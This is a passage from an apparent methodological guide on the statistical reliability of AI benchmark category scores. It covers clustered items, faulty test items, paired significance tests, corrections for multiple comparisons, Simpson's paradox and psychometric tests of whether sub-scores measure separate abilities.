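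Miller advises against trying to reduce the uncertainty by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's answers. At temperature zero, a model always gives its more likely answer, so a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes zero. If the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run at the normal setting. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. If the chances are spread evenly from one third to 1, the average score rises from 67% to 75%, although the model is no better.

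Averaging several runs makes interval methods harder to apply because an item can then have a fractional score, such as 2/3, while the Wilson and Beta formulas need counts of right and wrong answers. Miller's formula accepts fractional scores but is unreliable with few items. Bowyer and colleagues outline a multilevel Bayesian model for scores based on several attempts, but they don't test it.

### Several items from one source

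Items often come in groups, such as several reading questions about one passage or many coding tasks from one software project. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so five questions about one passage provide less evidence than five about different passages.

The effect can be large. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests, first treating every question as independent and then allowing for the groups. On DROP, which has thousands of questions about a few hundred passages, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. It nearly doubled on MGSM, where the same mathematics problems appear in several languages. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, it rose by only 10%.

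A classic formula from survey research predicts the increase. With m items from each source, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in item results that comes from differences between sources. If ρ is 0, grouping has no effect, and if it is 1, all the items from one source count as a single item. Suppose that the 30 coding items in the invented benchmark come from six projects, five from each, and that ρ is 0.3. The factor is √2.2, or about 1.5, and Model B's standard error rises from 8.4 to 12.4 points. The 30 items are then worth about 14 independent ones.

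In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether evaluators can use this formula to plan a test. In one experiment, a small mathematics model attempted problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a school mathematics problem from one template. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 results from fewer and fewer templates. The standard error below is the spread of the scores over 1,000 draws.

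| Templates | Problems per template | Standard error | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

All four tests have 100 problems, and their ordinary intervals are about equally wide. But with only ten templates, the interval misses the score on the full pool about half the time. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation here, so going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard error by only about 2%.

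To predict these increases, Qiu estimated ρ from results on 15 of the original questions behind the templates, then tested the predictions on templates from other questions. The predicted standard error with ten templates was 3.49 times that with 100, and the measured ratio was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%.

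The classic formula needed an adjustment to reach this accuracy. Drawing 100 templates from a limited pool uses up much of the pool, so the scores vary less from draw to draw than they would with an unlimited supply. Without a correction for this, the predicted ratios were 13% to 21% too low. The correction is appropriate for estimating a score on the whole pool, but not for estimating the true score on an unlimited supply of similar items.

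The effect was much weaker for software tasks. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 projects, and differences between projects accounted for only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. Choosing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random still raised the standard error from 7.1 to 9.0 points, making the score about as precise as one from 26 random tasks. As long as the test used at least two projects, public results from ten earlier systems could predict the typical increase to within 3%, and three systems were nearly enough. This kind of planning therefore takes almost no extra work when a benchmark publishes item outcomes.

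Qiu recommends labelling the source of every item, estimating ρ from earlier results or from a trial with at least 15 sources, and using enough sources to reach the required precision. After the test, evaluators should multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the factor above. This correction restored coverage to 93–98% in the mathematics tests with repeated templates. It did not work for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was as low as 76%.

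The earlier results matter because a test with few sources contains little information about how sources differ. Miller's method and similar ones estimate these differences from the tested items alone. When Qiu resampled whole projects within a test, the intervals had 53% coverage with two projects and 0% with one. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with small sets of grouped items, only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the right coverage.

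Qiu's evidence comes from one small model on the mathematics problems and from many systems on a single software benchmark. The value of ρ also varies between systems, so an estimate from earlier ones can guide planning but may be wrong for a new model. A sub-score based on 40 items from two sources needs a wider interval than one based on 40 items from 40 sources, and readers can tell the two apart only if the publisher reports the number of sources.

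### Errors outside the interval

All of these intervals measure how much a score would change if the items were drawn again from the same pool. If the pool is wrong for the purpose or the marking is faulty, even a narrow interval can be far from the score a reader wants, and adding more items will narrow it without bringing it closer.

Unrepresentative items are one cause of uncertainty. Qiu's software experiment drew projects with equal probability and then took the same number of tasks from each. This changed the mix of tasks, which lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points compared with the full benchmark. The full benchmark is also selective, because all its projects are written in Python and its makers removed tasks with unclear descriptions. A score on it may therefore be too optimistic for a company whose bug reports are vague or whose software uses another language.

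The marking can also be wrong. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists faulty grading as a kind of bad item, alongside wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and items that test the wrong skill, and notes that one or two such items can decide the order of the leading models. When another AI model marks the answers, its preferences add further error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that adding items can't remove the error caused by a single judge favouring particular systems.

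Even a few bad items can matter when most models do well. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. Before the questions were revised, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models compared; afterwards, it ranked second from the top. Truong and colleagues used correlations like those OpenEval used to look for faulty items in nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

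Faulty items tend to be among the hardest ones. If the answer key is wrong, models with the right answer fail, and the item looks difficult. Suppose 25 of a benchmark's 500 items (5%) are impossible to pass. A "hard" category made up of the 50 items that models fail most often will probably include all 25, so half of the category would be faulty.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a real case. OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task, and another team checked the problems they found. At least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

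- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One task required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The percentage corresponds to 82 tasks. A model that solved every sound task but none of these 82 would score 84% on the full benchmark and only 41% on the 138 tasks. The Wilson interval for the 41% score would be 33% to 49%, even though the model had solved every sound task.

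The audit is strong evidence against treating a low score on the hardest tasks as a lack of programming skill. OpenAI didn't review the easier tasks, so the audit doesn't show that flaws are rarer among them, and we can't assume that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

A high score on flawed tasks is no more reliable than a low one, because a model may remember the expected solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning referred to an unstated parameter that it recalled from a later version of the software. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact problem details for some tasks.

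OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a human reviewer found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, which lowers scores, and others were so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%, more than the share of sound tasks, so they must have passed some broken ones.

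## When is a difference between sub-scores real?

Most claims about sub-scores compare two of them, for example that one model beats another at law, or that a model is worse at chemistry than at physics. Separate intervals for the two scores are a poor test of such a claim because they can overlap even when the difference is real. A table with dozens of categories will also usually contain some striking differences even when all of them are due to chance.

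### Two models on the same items

Suppose Models A and B each attempt the same 40 items once. Model A solves 30 (75%) and Model B solves 25 (62.5%). This table counts the items by which models solved them.

| | B solved | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A solved | 21 | 9 |
| A failed | 4 | 6 |

The models had the same outcome on 27 items, so only the 13 items that one model solved and the other didn't give evidence about which is better. If the models were equally good, each of those 13 would be as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. Thirteen tosses can come out in 2¹³ = 8,192 ways, and 1,093 of those (13.3%) have nine or more heads. A nine-to-four split in B's favour would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided probability is twice that, or about 27%.

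This figure is the p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 5%. A lead of 12.5 points on 40 items is therefore weak evidence that A is better.

The procedure is the exact McNemar test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses it to compare that model with Llama 3.1 and notes that it is more powerful than an unpaired test because it controls for item difficulty. If a category happens to contain many hard items, both models score lower, and the paired comparison cancels most of that effect. In the example, the standard error of the difference is 8.8 points with pairing and 10.3 without. Pairing helps more when the models tend to solve the same items.

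The p-value depends on the overlap as well as on the two scores. If A had solved everything B solved plus five more items, the split would be 5–0 and the p-value 0.06. With the smallest possible overlap, the split would be 15–10 and the p-value 0.42. Readers who have only the two scores can't tell these cases apart, but they can conclude that a five-item lead is never significant on this test, because the smallest significant split is 6–0. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) runs no test where fewer than five items separate the models. In one of its German-language settings, GPT-4o-mini was 14.3 points ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a p-value of 0.39.

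If each model is run several times per item, the runs have to be combined into one outcome per item before the significance test. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, takes the majority result of three runs on each of 268 questions. The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 (20.1%) and Gemini Flash (18.4%) was not significant (p = 0.24), but GPT-5.2 was clearly behind both at 10.6%.

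A large gap on a few items can disappear when more items are added. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Opus 5 on flawed engineering problems under different prompts and recorded how often it rejected them. On 20 problems about beams, it rejected 60% under one prompt and 40% under another (p = 0.12). On 20 problems about disks, it rejected 40% under the first prompt and 55% under the second. Over all 40 problems, the rates were 50% and 47.5%. Twenty items can still be enough to detect a very large effect. Another change of prompt raised the rejection rate on the beam problems from 40% to 95%, and all 11 problems with different outcomes were rejected only under the new prompt (p = 0.001).

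A p-value of 0.27 doesn't mean that the models are equal. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian comparisons for small sets, partly because they give the probability that one model is better. Their simplest version uses only the two scores and assumes that every true score is equally likely beforehand. For 30 and 25 correct answers out of 40, it gives A about an 88% chance of having the higher true sub-score. That is reason enough to pick A if someone has to choose a model today with no other information, but publishing the claim that A is better would require more items.

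### The smallest difference a category can detect

How many more items depends on the size of the true difference. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test would find significant 80% of the time:

2.8 × s / √n

In the formula, n is the number of items, and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two models' results on each item (1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, 0 otherwise). The 2.8 is 1.96, for the 5% threshold, plus 0.84, for clearing that threshold in 80% of cases. In the example, s² is 13/40 − (5/40)² = 0.309, so s is 0.556, and the formula gives these results.

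| Items in the category | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 25 | 31 points |
| 40 | 25 points |
| 100 | 16 points |
| 400 | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 5 points |

A category of 40 items can reliably detect only a difference twice as large as the one observed. Detecting a true difference of 12.5 points would take about 155 items. (The formula relies on a normal approximation, so the first rows are rough.)

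Planners can easily underestimate how many items a category needs. It needs 1,028 to separate a model at 65% from one at 60% when their results have a correlation of 0.3. Kotawala shows that three widely used formulas and calculators lead to 515 if the user multiplies their answer for separate samples by one minus the correlation, which looks like the natural adjustment for pairing.

Kotawala also applied the formula to 40 comparisons of small open models on four tests. Pairing typically cut the required number of items by more than half. Even so, the tests had too few items to resolve any of the seven gaps of up to 2 points, or four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points. They could resolve all the larger gaps. These were whole tests, one with 10,042 items, and most categories are far smaller.

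A difference in total scores may come mostly from a few categories. On MMLU-Pro, the models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart. If the items were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap. But the gap came mainly from certain subjects, so a different choice of subjects could have changed it a lot. When Kotawala adjusts for this, the estimate rises to 13,621 items, slightly more than the 12,032 in the benchmark. There are nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten, and the adjustment raises the number of gaps the benchmark can't detect from four to six. The adjustment is based on only 14 subjects, though, and when Kotawala left out one subject at a time, the count fell to five in 3 of the 14 cases.

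Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured a closely related quantity: how far apart two models must be on a full benchmark before a small subset of it puts them in the right order at least 80% of the time. Developers run such subsets, called micro-benchmarks, to save time. The study used recorded results from several hundred models. In each of 50 trials, they selected subsets of 10 to 1,000 items and compared the order of 50 other models on each subset with their order on the full benchmark.

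With 50 random items from MMLU-Pro, models had to be about 6.6 points apart for the subset to order them, and with 100 items about 4.4. With ten random items from MMLU, the gap had to be 20 points. Methods that use earlier models' results to choose items did better on very small subsets. With ten items, the best method needed a gap of 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard (the paper's abstract gives 4) and 6.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At around 250 items, random selection was about as good as these methods on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could order models 2 points apart.

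These gaps are much smaller than the ones in the table because the standard is lower. Getting the order right 80% of the time requires only the 0.84 in the formula, not the full 2.8. With s = 0.556, the formula predicts gaps of 6.6 points for 50 items and 4.7 for 100, very close to what Yauney and colleagues measured. A subset can therefore usefully indicate which of two models is ahead with far fewer items than it would need to prove it.

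Similar models are harder to order. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, and no method of selecting 25 items could reliably order those pairs. For an ordinary category such as law, results from randomly selected items are a better guide than results from items selected to predict the total score, because nobody chose the law items for that purpose.

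### One model on two categories

When a model scores lower in one category than in another, the two scores come from different items, so a paired test is impossible. Chance alone can produce a sizeable gap. In the invented benchmark from the first section, Model A got 60% on 30 coding items and 50% on 20 law items. With a single run per item, the standard error of that 10-point difference is 14 points.

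More items would shrink this error, but the law items may also be harder than the others. Comparing the model with other models on the same items accounts for differences in difficulty. Model A got 85% on arithmetic and 40% on laboratory safety. Suppose twenty other models average 80% on arithmetic and 30% on laboratory safety. Model A is then 5 points above the group average on arithmetic and 10 points above it on laboratory safety, so its lowest score is a relative strength.

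Comparing a model with only one other is not enough to show that it is weak in an area. If Model A beats Model B by 10 points on arithmetic but trails it by 20 on laboratory safety, B could be unusually good at laboratory safety. Even with a larger group, the answer depends on which models are in it. Almost any general model would seem weak at coding next to twenty models trained mainly on code.

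*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with users' preferences between models' answers. A win rate is already relative, because a hard prompt is hard for both models. None of the eight Claude models in the dataset ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing and analysis. The paper then tests whether each model's win rate in a category differs from its win rate everywhere else. The strongest result was for minimax-m1 in mathematics, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses, more than eight standard errors above its usual rate. That difference is far too large to be explained by chance, even as the largest of many comparisons, although the test assumes that the votes are independent and that the model faced similar opponents in each category.

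Gaps in percentage points can mislead when categories differ a lot in difficulty. If the group averages 95% in a category, no model can be more than 5 points above it. Calibrated difficulty avoids this by placing models and items on a common scale, using results from many models. In the simplest version, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability is one unit above the group's would get 73% on items where the group gets 50%, and 96% on items where the group gets 90%. The same advantage in ability gives a lead of 23 points in the harder category and 6 in the easier one, so the smaller lead doesn't mean the model has a special weakness in the easier category.

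Human baselines are a third option. If qualified people get 90% on one category and 60% on another, a model with 60% on both is 30 points below them on the first and level with them on the second. This is the right comparison for an employer who wants to know where a model can match the company's staff. It is a poor way to equalise difficulty for models, because different tasks are hard for people and for models. For example, many children can follow a picture that a model misreads.

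None of this is necessary when the question is only how often the model succeeds. A laboratory that can't tolerate wrong safety advice has good reason to reject a model that scores 40%, even if every other model scores lower.

### False alarms across many categories

A 5% threshold means that a test of two equally good models will wrongly find a difference up to 5% of the time. Someone who compares the same two models in k categories gets k chances to be wrong. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^k.

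| Comparisons | A benchmark with this many categories | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 5% |
| 14 | MMLU-Pro | 51% |
| 23 | FrontierMath (early 2025) | 69% |
| 57 | MMLU | 95% |

A reader who tests two equally good models on each MMLU subject at the 5% level should expect about three significant differences by chance. The false-positive rate is somewhat lower for subjects with few questions, because an exact test often can't have a rate of exactly 5%. With 13 deciding items (those only one model gets right), for example, only a split of 11–2 or more lopsided is significant, and that happens by chance 2.2% of the time.

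Readers can run into the same problem without doing any tests, just by looking for the lowest score. Suppose a benchmark has 20 categories of 25 items, and a model's true sub-score is 70% in every one. The standard error of each score is 9.2 points. Some categories will draw harder items than others, and the lowest of the 20 scores will be on average about 1.87 standard errors below the true value. The model's "worst" category will therefore score about 53% and its "best" about 86%, even though the model is equally good at all 20.

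If an evaluator then tests the worst category on 25 fresh items, the expected score is 70%, a rise of 17 points with no change in the model. This is regression to the mean. A result picked for being extreme will usually be less extreme the next time. A developer who trained the model on that category between the two tests could easily credit the training with the whole rise. Repeating the original 25 items would not reveal the mistake, because it would average out only the random variation between runs, and the same hard items would still be there.

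The top model on a leaderboard is there partly by luck, so its score tends to be inflated. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) randomly split each of 14 benchmarks in half, found the top model on one half, and scored it again on the other. Its first score was off by 2.4 points on average. To estimate the inflation on a full benchmark, they repeatedly draw smaller sets of its items, rank the models on each set, and measure how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the whole benchmark. They then scale the result down because smaller sets are noisier. This correction reduced the average error in the split test to 0.7 points.

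The largest estimates were 3.9 and 3.1 points, on the two benchmarks with only 50 items. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500, the estimate was 0.9 points. That is small, but 7 of the 13 new records on that benchmark in 2025 were improvements of less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues studied the ranking of models, not categories, but picking out the lowest category is the same kind of selection, and that category often has fewer than 50 items. The bias is greatest where the true scores are close together. A category that is truly 40 points below the rest will come last because it is weak, and its score will change very little on a retest.

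### Corrections, and what they miss

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 14 subjects, each p-value must be below 0.0036, and for 57, below 0.0009. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. On a paired test, if one model wins every item on which the two models differ, it needs ten such items to reach significance with 14 subjects and twelve with 57, compared with six for a single comparison.

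The Holm correction gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It tests the smallest p-value against 5% divided by the number of comparisons, then reduces the divisor by one for each next-smallest p-value, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) reports a two-point difference between Gemini and Grok on 546 patient descriptions. Correcting for four comparisons raised the p-value from 0.035 to 0.104, so the difference was no longer significant at the 5% level.

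The false discovery rate is a looser standard that limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings to, say, 5%. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of m with 0.05 × i / m. It counts the largest p-value below its limit as significant, along with all the smaller ones. Suppose the five smallest p-values from 14 subjects are 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.030, and the others are above 0.2. Without correction, all five are significant. Bonferroni and Holm keep only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four, because 0.012 is below 0.05 × 4 / 14 = 0.014, while 0.030 is above its limit of 0.018.

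This is attractive for a list of possible weaknesses, where one wrong entry does little harm, but it guarantees nothing about any single entry. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied it to 166 tests, of which 77 survived, and notes that the method doesn't identify which of the 77 are false.

The main objection to strict correction is that it hides real weaknesses, and this objection is sound for small categories. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated tests with right-or-wrong items. Bonferroni detected real effects 21% of the time, Holm 22% and Benjamini-Hochberg 26%. The corrected tests were stricter than necessary, since false alarms occurred in only 2% to 3% of the simulations, and almost never in sets of 15 items, when 5% was permitted. Many differences remain significant after strict correction when effects are large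 or there is a lot of data. In *XREPOTEST* (2026), which tests how well models write software tests, 56 of 90 comparisons across 25 settings were still significant after Holm's correction.

Fresh items offer a way to catch more weaknesses without more false alarms. Take the benchmark with 20 categories of 25 items again, but suppose that one category is truly weak, at 50%, while the other 19 are at 70%. An evaluator who knows to expect 70% could use either of two plans:

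- Bonferroni flags a category only if the model gets 10 or fewer of its 25 items right. This catches the weak category 21% of the time, and there is about a 3% chance of wrongly flagging another.
- A two-stage plan flags every category with 13 or fewer right, with no correction, then tests each flagged category on 100 new items and keeps it if the model gets 61 or fewer right. This catches the weak category 65% of the time, and the chance of a false alarm is again about 3%.

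The second plan finds the weakness three times as often and uses about 150 extra items on average. The first stage alone wrongly flags an average of almost one category per test, so its results are fine as a list of categories to check but not as findings.

The two-stage plan requires new items. When there are none, an evaluator can split each category in advance, look for weaknesses in one half, and keep the other half to confirm them, which makes the first stage noisier. The confirming items must also be new to the model, so a developer who trains a model on the first set can't reuse that set as the check.

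Another option is to name the important categories before seeing any results. A hospital that cares only about drug doses and emergencies has two comparisons to correct for, however many categories the benchmark has. For a test with 57 subjects, the threshold is then 0.025 instead of 0.0009. This works only if the choice came first. Someone who looks at the results for all 57 subjects, picks the two worst and then corrects for two comparisons has corrected for far too few.

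In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tried to make a model better at picking the best of four answers by adding one sentence of guidance to its instructions for each of five categories. They committed the sentences to their code repository before collecting any data, so they couldn't keep rewording a sentence until its category improved. Accuracy rose by 12 points in mathematics, which has 183 items, and by 3.3 points in safety. Two other categories changed by less than their margins of error. In the fifth, following precise instructions, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 32.1%, a net loss of about three items out of 159. The gain in mathematics is the most convincing of these changes, but it may be somewhat inflated, because fixing the sentences did not commit them to a prediction of which category would gain most.

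Authors can also report differences without correcting for multiple comparisons if they label them honestly. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), which studies bias across nine domains, didn't correct its tests across all nine and says it therefore treats patterns across domains as descriptive.

### Winning every category and losing the total

Category scores can favor one model while the total favors the other. In this example, two models each attempt 200 items, but with different mixes of easy and hard items.

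| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 45 of 50 (90%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Hard items | 60 of 150 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Total | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 135 of 200 (67.5%) |

Model A scores 10 points higher than Model B on both easy and hard items, yet its total is 15 points lower because three quarters of its items were hard, compared with one quarter of B's. With equal numbers of easy and hard items, A would have scored 65% and B 55%.

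Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Nonparametric Distributed Learning Architecture for Big Data* (2015) gives the figures for a famous case, admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 45% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, but the results for individual departments didn't show a strong bias in favor of men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

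The reversal cannot happen when both models attempt the same items and the total weights those items the same way. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) explains that a method that is better in every case must also be better on average, as long as the mix of cases is the same for both methods. This problem therefore differs from the one in the first section, where each model won some categories and the choice between two kinds of average changed which model ranked higher.

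The mix can differ because two developers report scores from different editions of a benchmark, or because a company compares models on the requests that its users happened to send to each. Items can also drop out. A content filter blocked some of Lail and Markham's items, so their conditions covered slightly different sets. When they repeated their main comparison on the 1,710 items that all conditions shared, the improvement was again 11.9 points.

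When two models were scored on different items, it is usually best to compare them only on the items they share, which also makes a paired test possible. If they share none, an evaluator can apply the same category weights to both, although the items within a category may still differ in difficulty. Sometimes a missing item should be counted as a failure, as when a model ran out of time on the hardest tasks and the evaluator dropped them from its score.

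## Do category labels mark separate abilities?

Two categories can measure the same ability even when a model's scores in them differ by more than chance. If the models that do well at chemistry are always the ones that do well at law, a reader can predict both scores from a model's total. Designers of school and professional exams have studied this problem for decades because candidates and colleges want a score for every part of an exam. Their methods need results from many test-takers.

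### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between test-takers that reflects true differences and not noise:

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Suppose many models attempt a 30-item coding category once each, and each score has a standard error of 8.4 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 225 / (225 + 71) = 0.76. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, reliability drops to 25 / (25 + 71) = 0.26. The same 30 items can therefore separate weak models from strong ones fairly well but be nearly useless for ranking models of similar strength.

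Nobody can observe true scores, but researchers can estimate reliability by giving the same test-takers two equivalent sets of items. The correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability.

### Haberman's test

In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed reporting a sub-score only if it predicts its own true value better than the total score does. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) explains this rule using a US exam for prospective primary-school teachers, which has 30 multiple-choice items in each of four subjects.

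Their invented candidate, Mary, gets 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4. Her total is 75 out of 120, close to the average of 78.6. An examiner could estimate her true mathematics score in two ways:

- From her mathematics score: 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1. The 0.85 is the reliability of the mathematics score, and it pulls the estimate towards the average because part of her low score is probably bad luck.
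- From her total: 19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3. The 0.31 is the average rise in the true mathematics score for each extra point on the total.

For one candidate, nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. Haberman's test compares the two methods over all candidates. It measures how much of the squared error each method removes, compared with guessing the average for everyone. For the estimate from the sub-score, this share is equal to the reliability. For the estimate from the total, it is

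(correlation between true sub-score and true total)² × reliability of the total

A sub-score has added value if the first number is larger than the second.

| Subject | Prediction from the sub-score | Prediction from the total | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |

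In three of the four subjects, the total score predicts a candidate's true subject score better than the 30 questions on that subject do, because the total uses 120 questions and the subjects are closely related. Mathematics is the exception because its sub-score is more reliable, not because the subject is unusually distinct. The total's reliability of 0.91 implies that true mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.91 with the true total, and the correlations for the other subjects are between 0.89 and 0.93.

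Even a long section can produce a sub-score that is less informative than the total. One fifth-grade assessment had 55 items on the meaning of words and phrases and 18 on comprehension. The sub-scores had reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.59, but predictions from the total score reached 0.87 and 0.78. The observed correlation of 0.65 between the two sub-scores understates how closely they are related, because noise in either score lowers a correlation. Testers correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The result is 0.65 / √(0.85 × 0.59) = 0.92, so without noise the two sections would have ranked the pupils in nearly the same order.

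Sinharay and colleagues also examined very short sections by dividing the teacher exam's mathematics and science items into three similar forms, each with ten items per subject. On the first form, 384 candidates got 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, so a teacher would probably have given them extra science lessons. On the second form, only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science. Another 373 candidates got 5 in mathematics and 7 in science on the first form, and only 49% of them did better in science on the second. Science scores on one form correlated 0.42 with science scores on another, but 0.50 with the combined mathematics and science score.

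### How often exam sub-scores pass

Most exams that researchers have checked do badly on Haberman's test. In a survey of 25 operational tests described by Sinharay and colleagues, 16 had no sub-score with added value, though several of those 16 reported sub-scores anyway. The sub-scores in the other nine had at least 24 items on average, and only some of them passed. Simulations in the same survey suggested that, to have added value, a sub-score needs about 20 items and a corrected correlation below about 0.85 with the other sub-scores.

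How many items a sub-score needs also depends on how broad the category is. One personality questionnaire has 30 sub-scores that average a reliability of 0.75 with only eight items each, because each covers a narrow trait such as anxiety. Eight questions would cover a school subject like mathematics poorly, since it includes algebra, geometry and reading charts. Partial credit can also make a short sub-score more reliable, because a mark from 0 to 4 can separate test-takers more finely than right or wrong. Rubric-based benchmarks such as HealthBench have this advantage, as long as the criteria for an answer aren't all met or missed together.

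Expert opinion alone is not enough to establish that categories measure separate abilities. An expert committee identified seven areas of performance for iSkills, a test of computer and information skills, but the results showed only one underlying ability. The test therefore reports a single score.

### Item response theory

AI researchers often look for separate abilities with item response theory, which describes each result as a contest between a model's ability and an item's difficulty. The previous section used its simplest form. The version in most of the studies below adds a second number for each item, its discrimination:

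chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of success if the item's discrimination is 1, 95% if it is 3, and 57% if it is 0.3. An item with high discrimination is therefore much better at separating models just above its difficulty from those just below it than an item with low discrimination.

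If a benchmark measures a single ability, one number per model should explain all the patterns in the results. Once that number is known, a model's success on one chemistry item should not help predict its success on other chemistry items. If it does, the chemistry items share something that the rest of the benchmark lacks.

Exams usually have thousands of test-takers and a modest number of items, but AI benchmarks have many more items than models. Federiakin (2025) notes in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that this makes the total score very reliable. But the estimates for individual items become unstable. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only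 28% of that discrimination in the other. Statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

### The domains of Humanity's Last Exam

Sharma and colleagues used results from 29 models on 428 multiple-choice items to test whether the subject domains of Humanity's Last Exam measure separate abilities. The standard way to test a proposed set of abilities doesn't work with so few models, so they used four simpler statistics. They simulated models with only one ability answering items as difficult and discriminating as the real ones, to see what results chance alone would produce. They counted a real result as evidence of separate domains only if fewer than 5% of the simulations gave one as extreme.

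The most sensitive statistic treats each item as a list of 29 ones and zeros, one for each model. If chemistry is a separate ability, the lists for chemistry items should resemble each other. Sharma and colleagues reduced the lists to their three main patterns of variation and found that the domain labels explained 3.5% of that variation. The single-ability simulations averaged 3.1%, and the cutoff was 4.2%. A second statistic subtracted the correlations that a single ability would produce. The remainder was almost the same for pairs of items from one domain (−0.462) as for pairs from different domains (−0.466).

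These negative results are informative only if the method could have detected separate abilities. Sharma and colleagues therefore also simulated models with two or three abilities that matched groups of domains. The table shows how often two of the four statistics detected the separate abilities.

| True correlation between the abilities | Detected from domain labels | Detected from model rankings |
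|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33–37% | 13–14% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 26–31% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 50–56% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80–97% |

Analysis by domain label would usually have detected separate abilities if their correlation was 0.8 or less. At a correlation of 0.9, it would have missed them about two thirds of the time, so Sharma and colleagues concede that they can't rule out small differences between domains.

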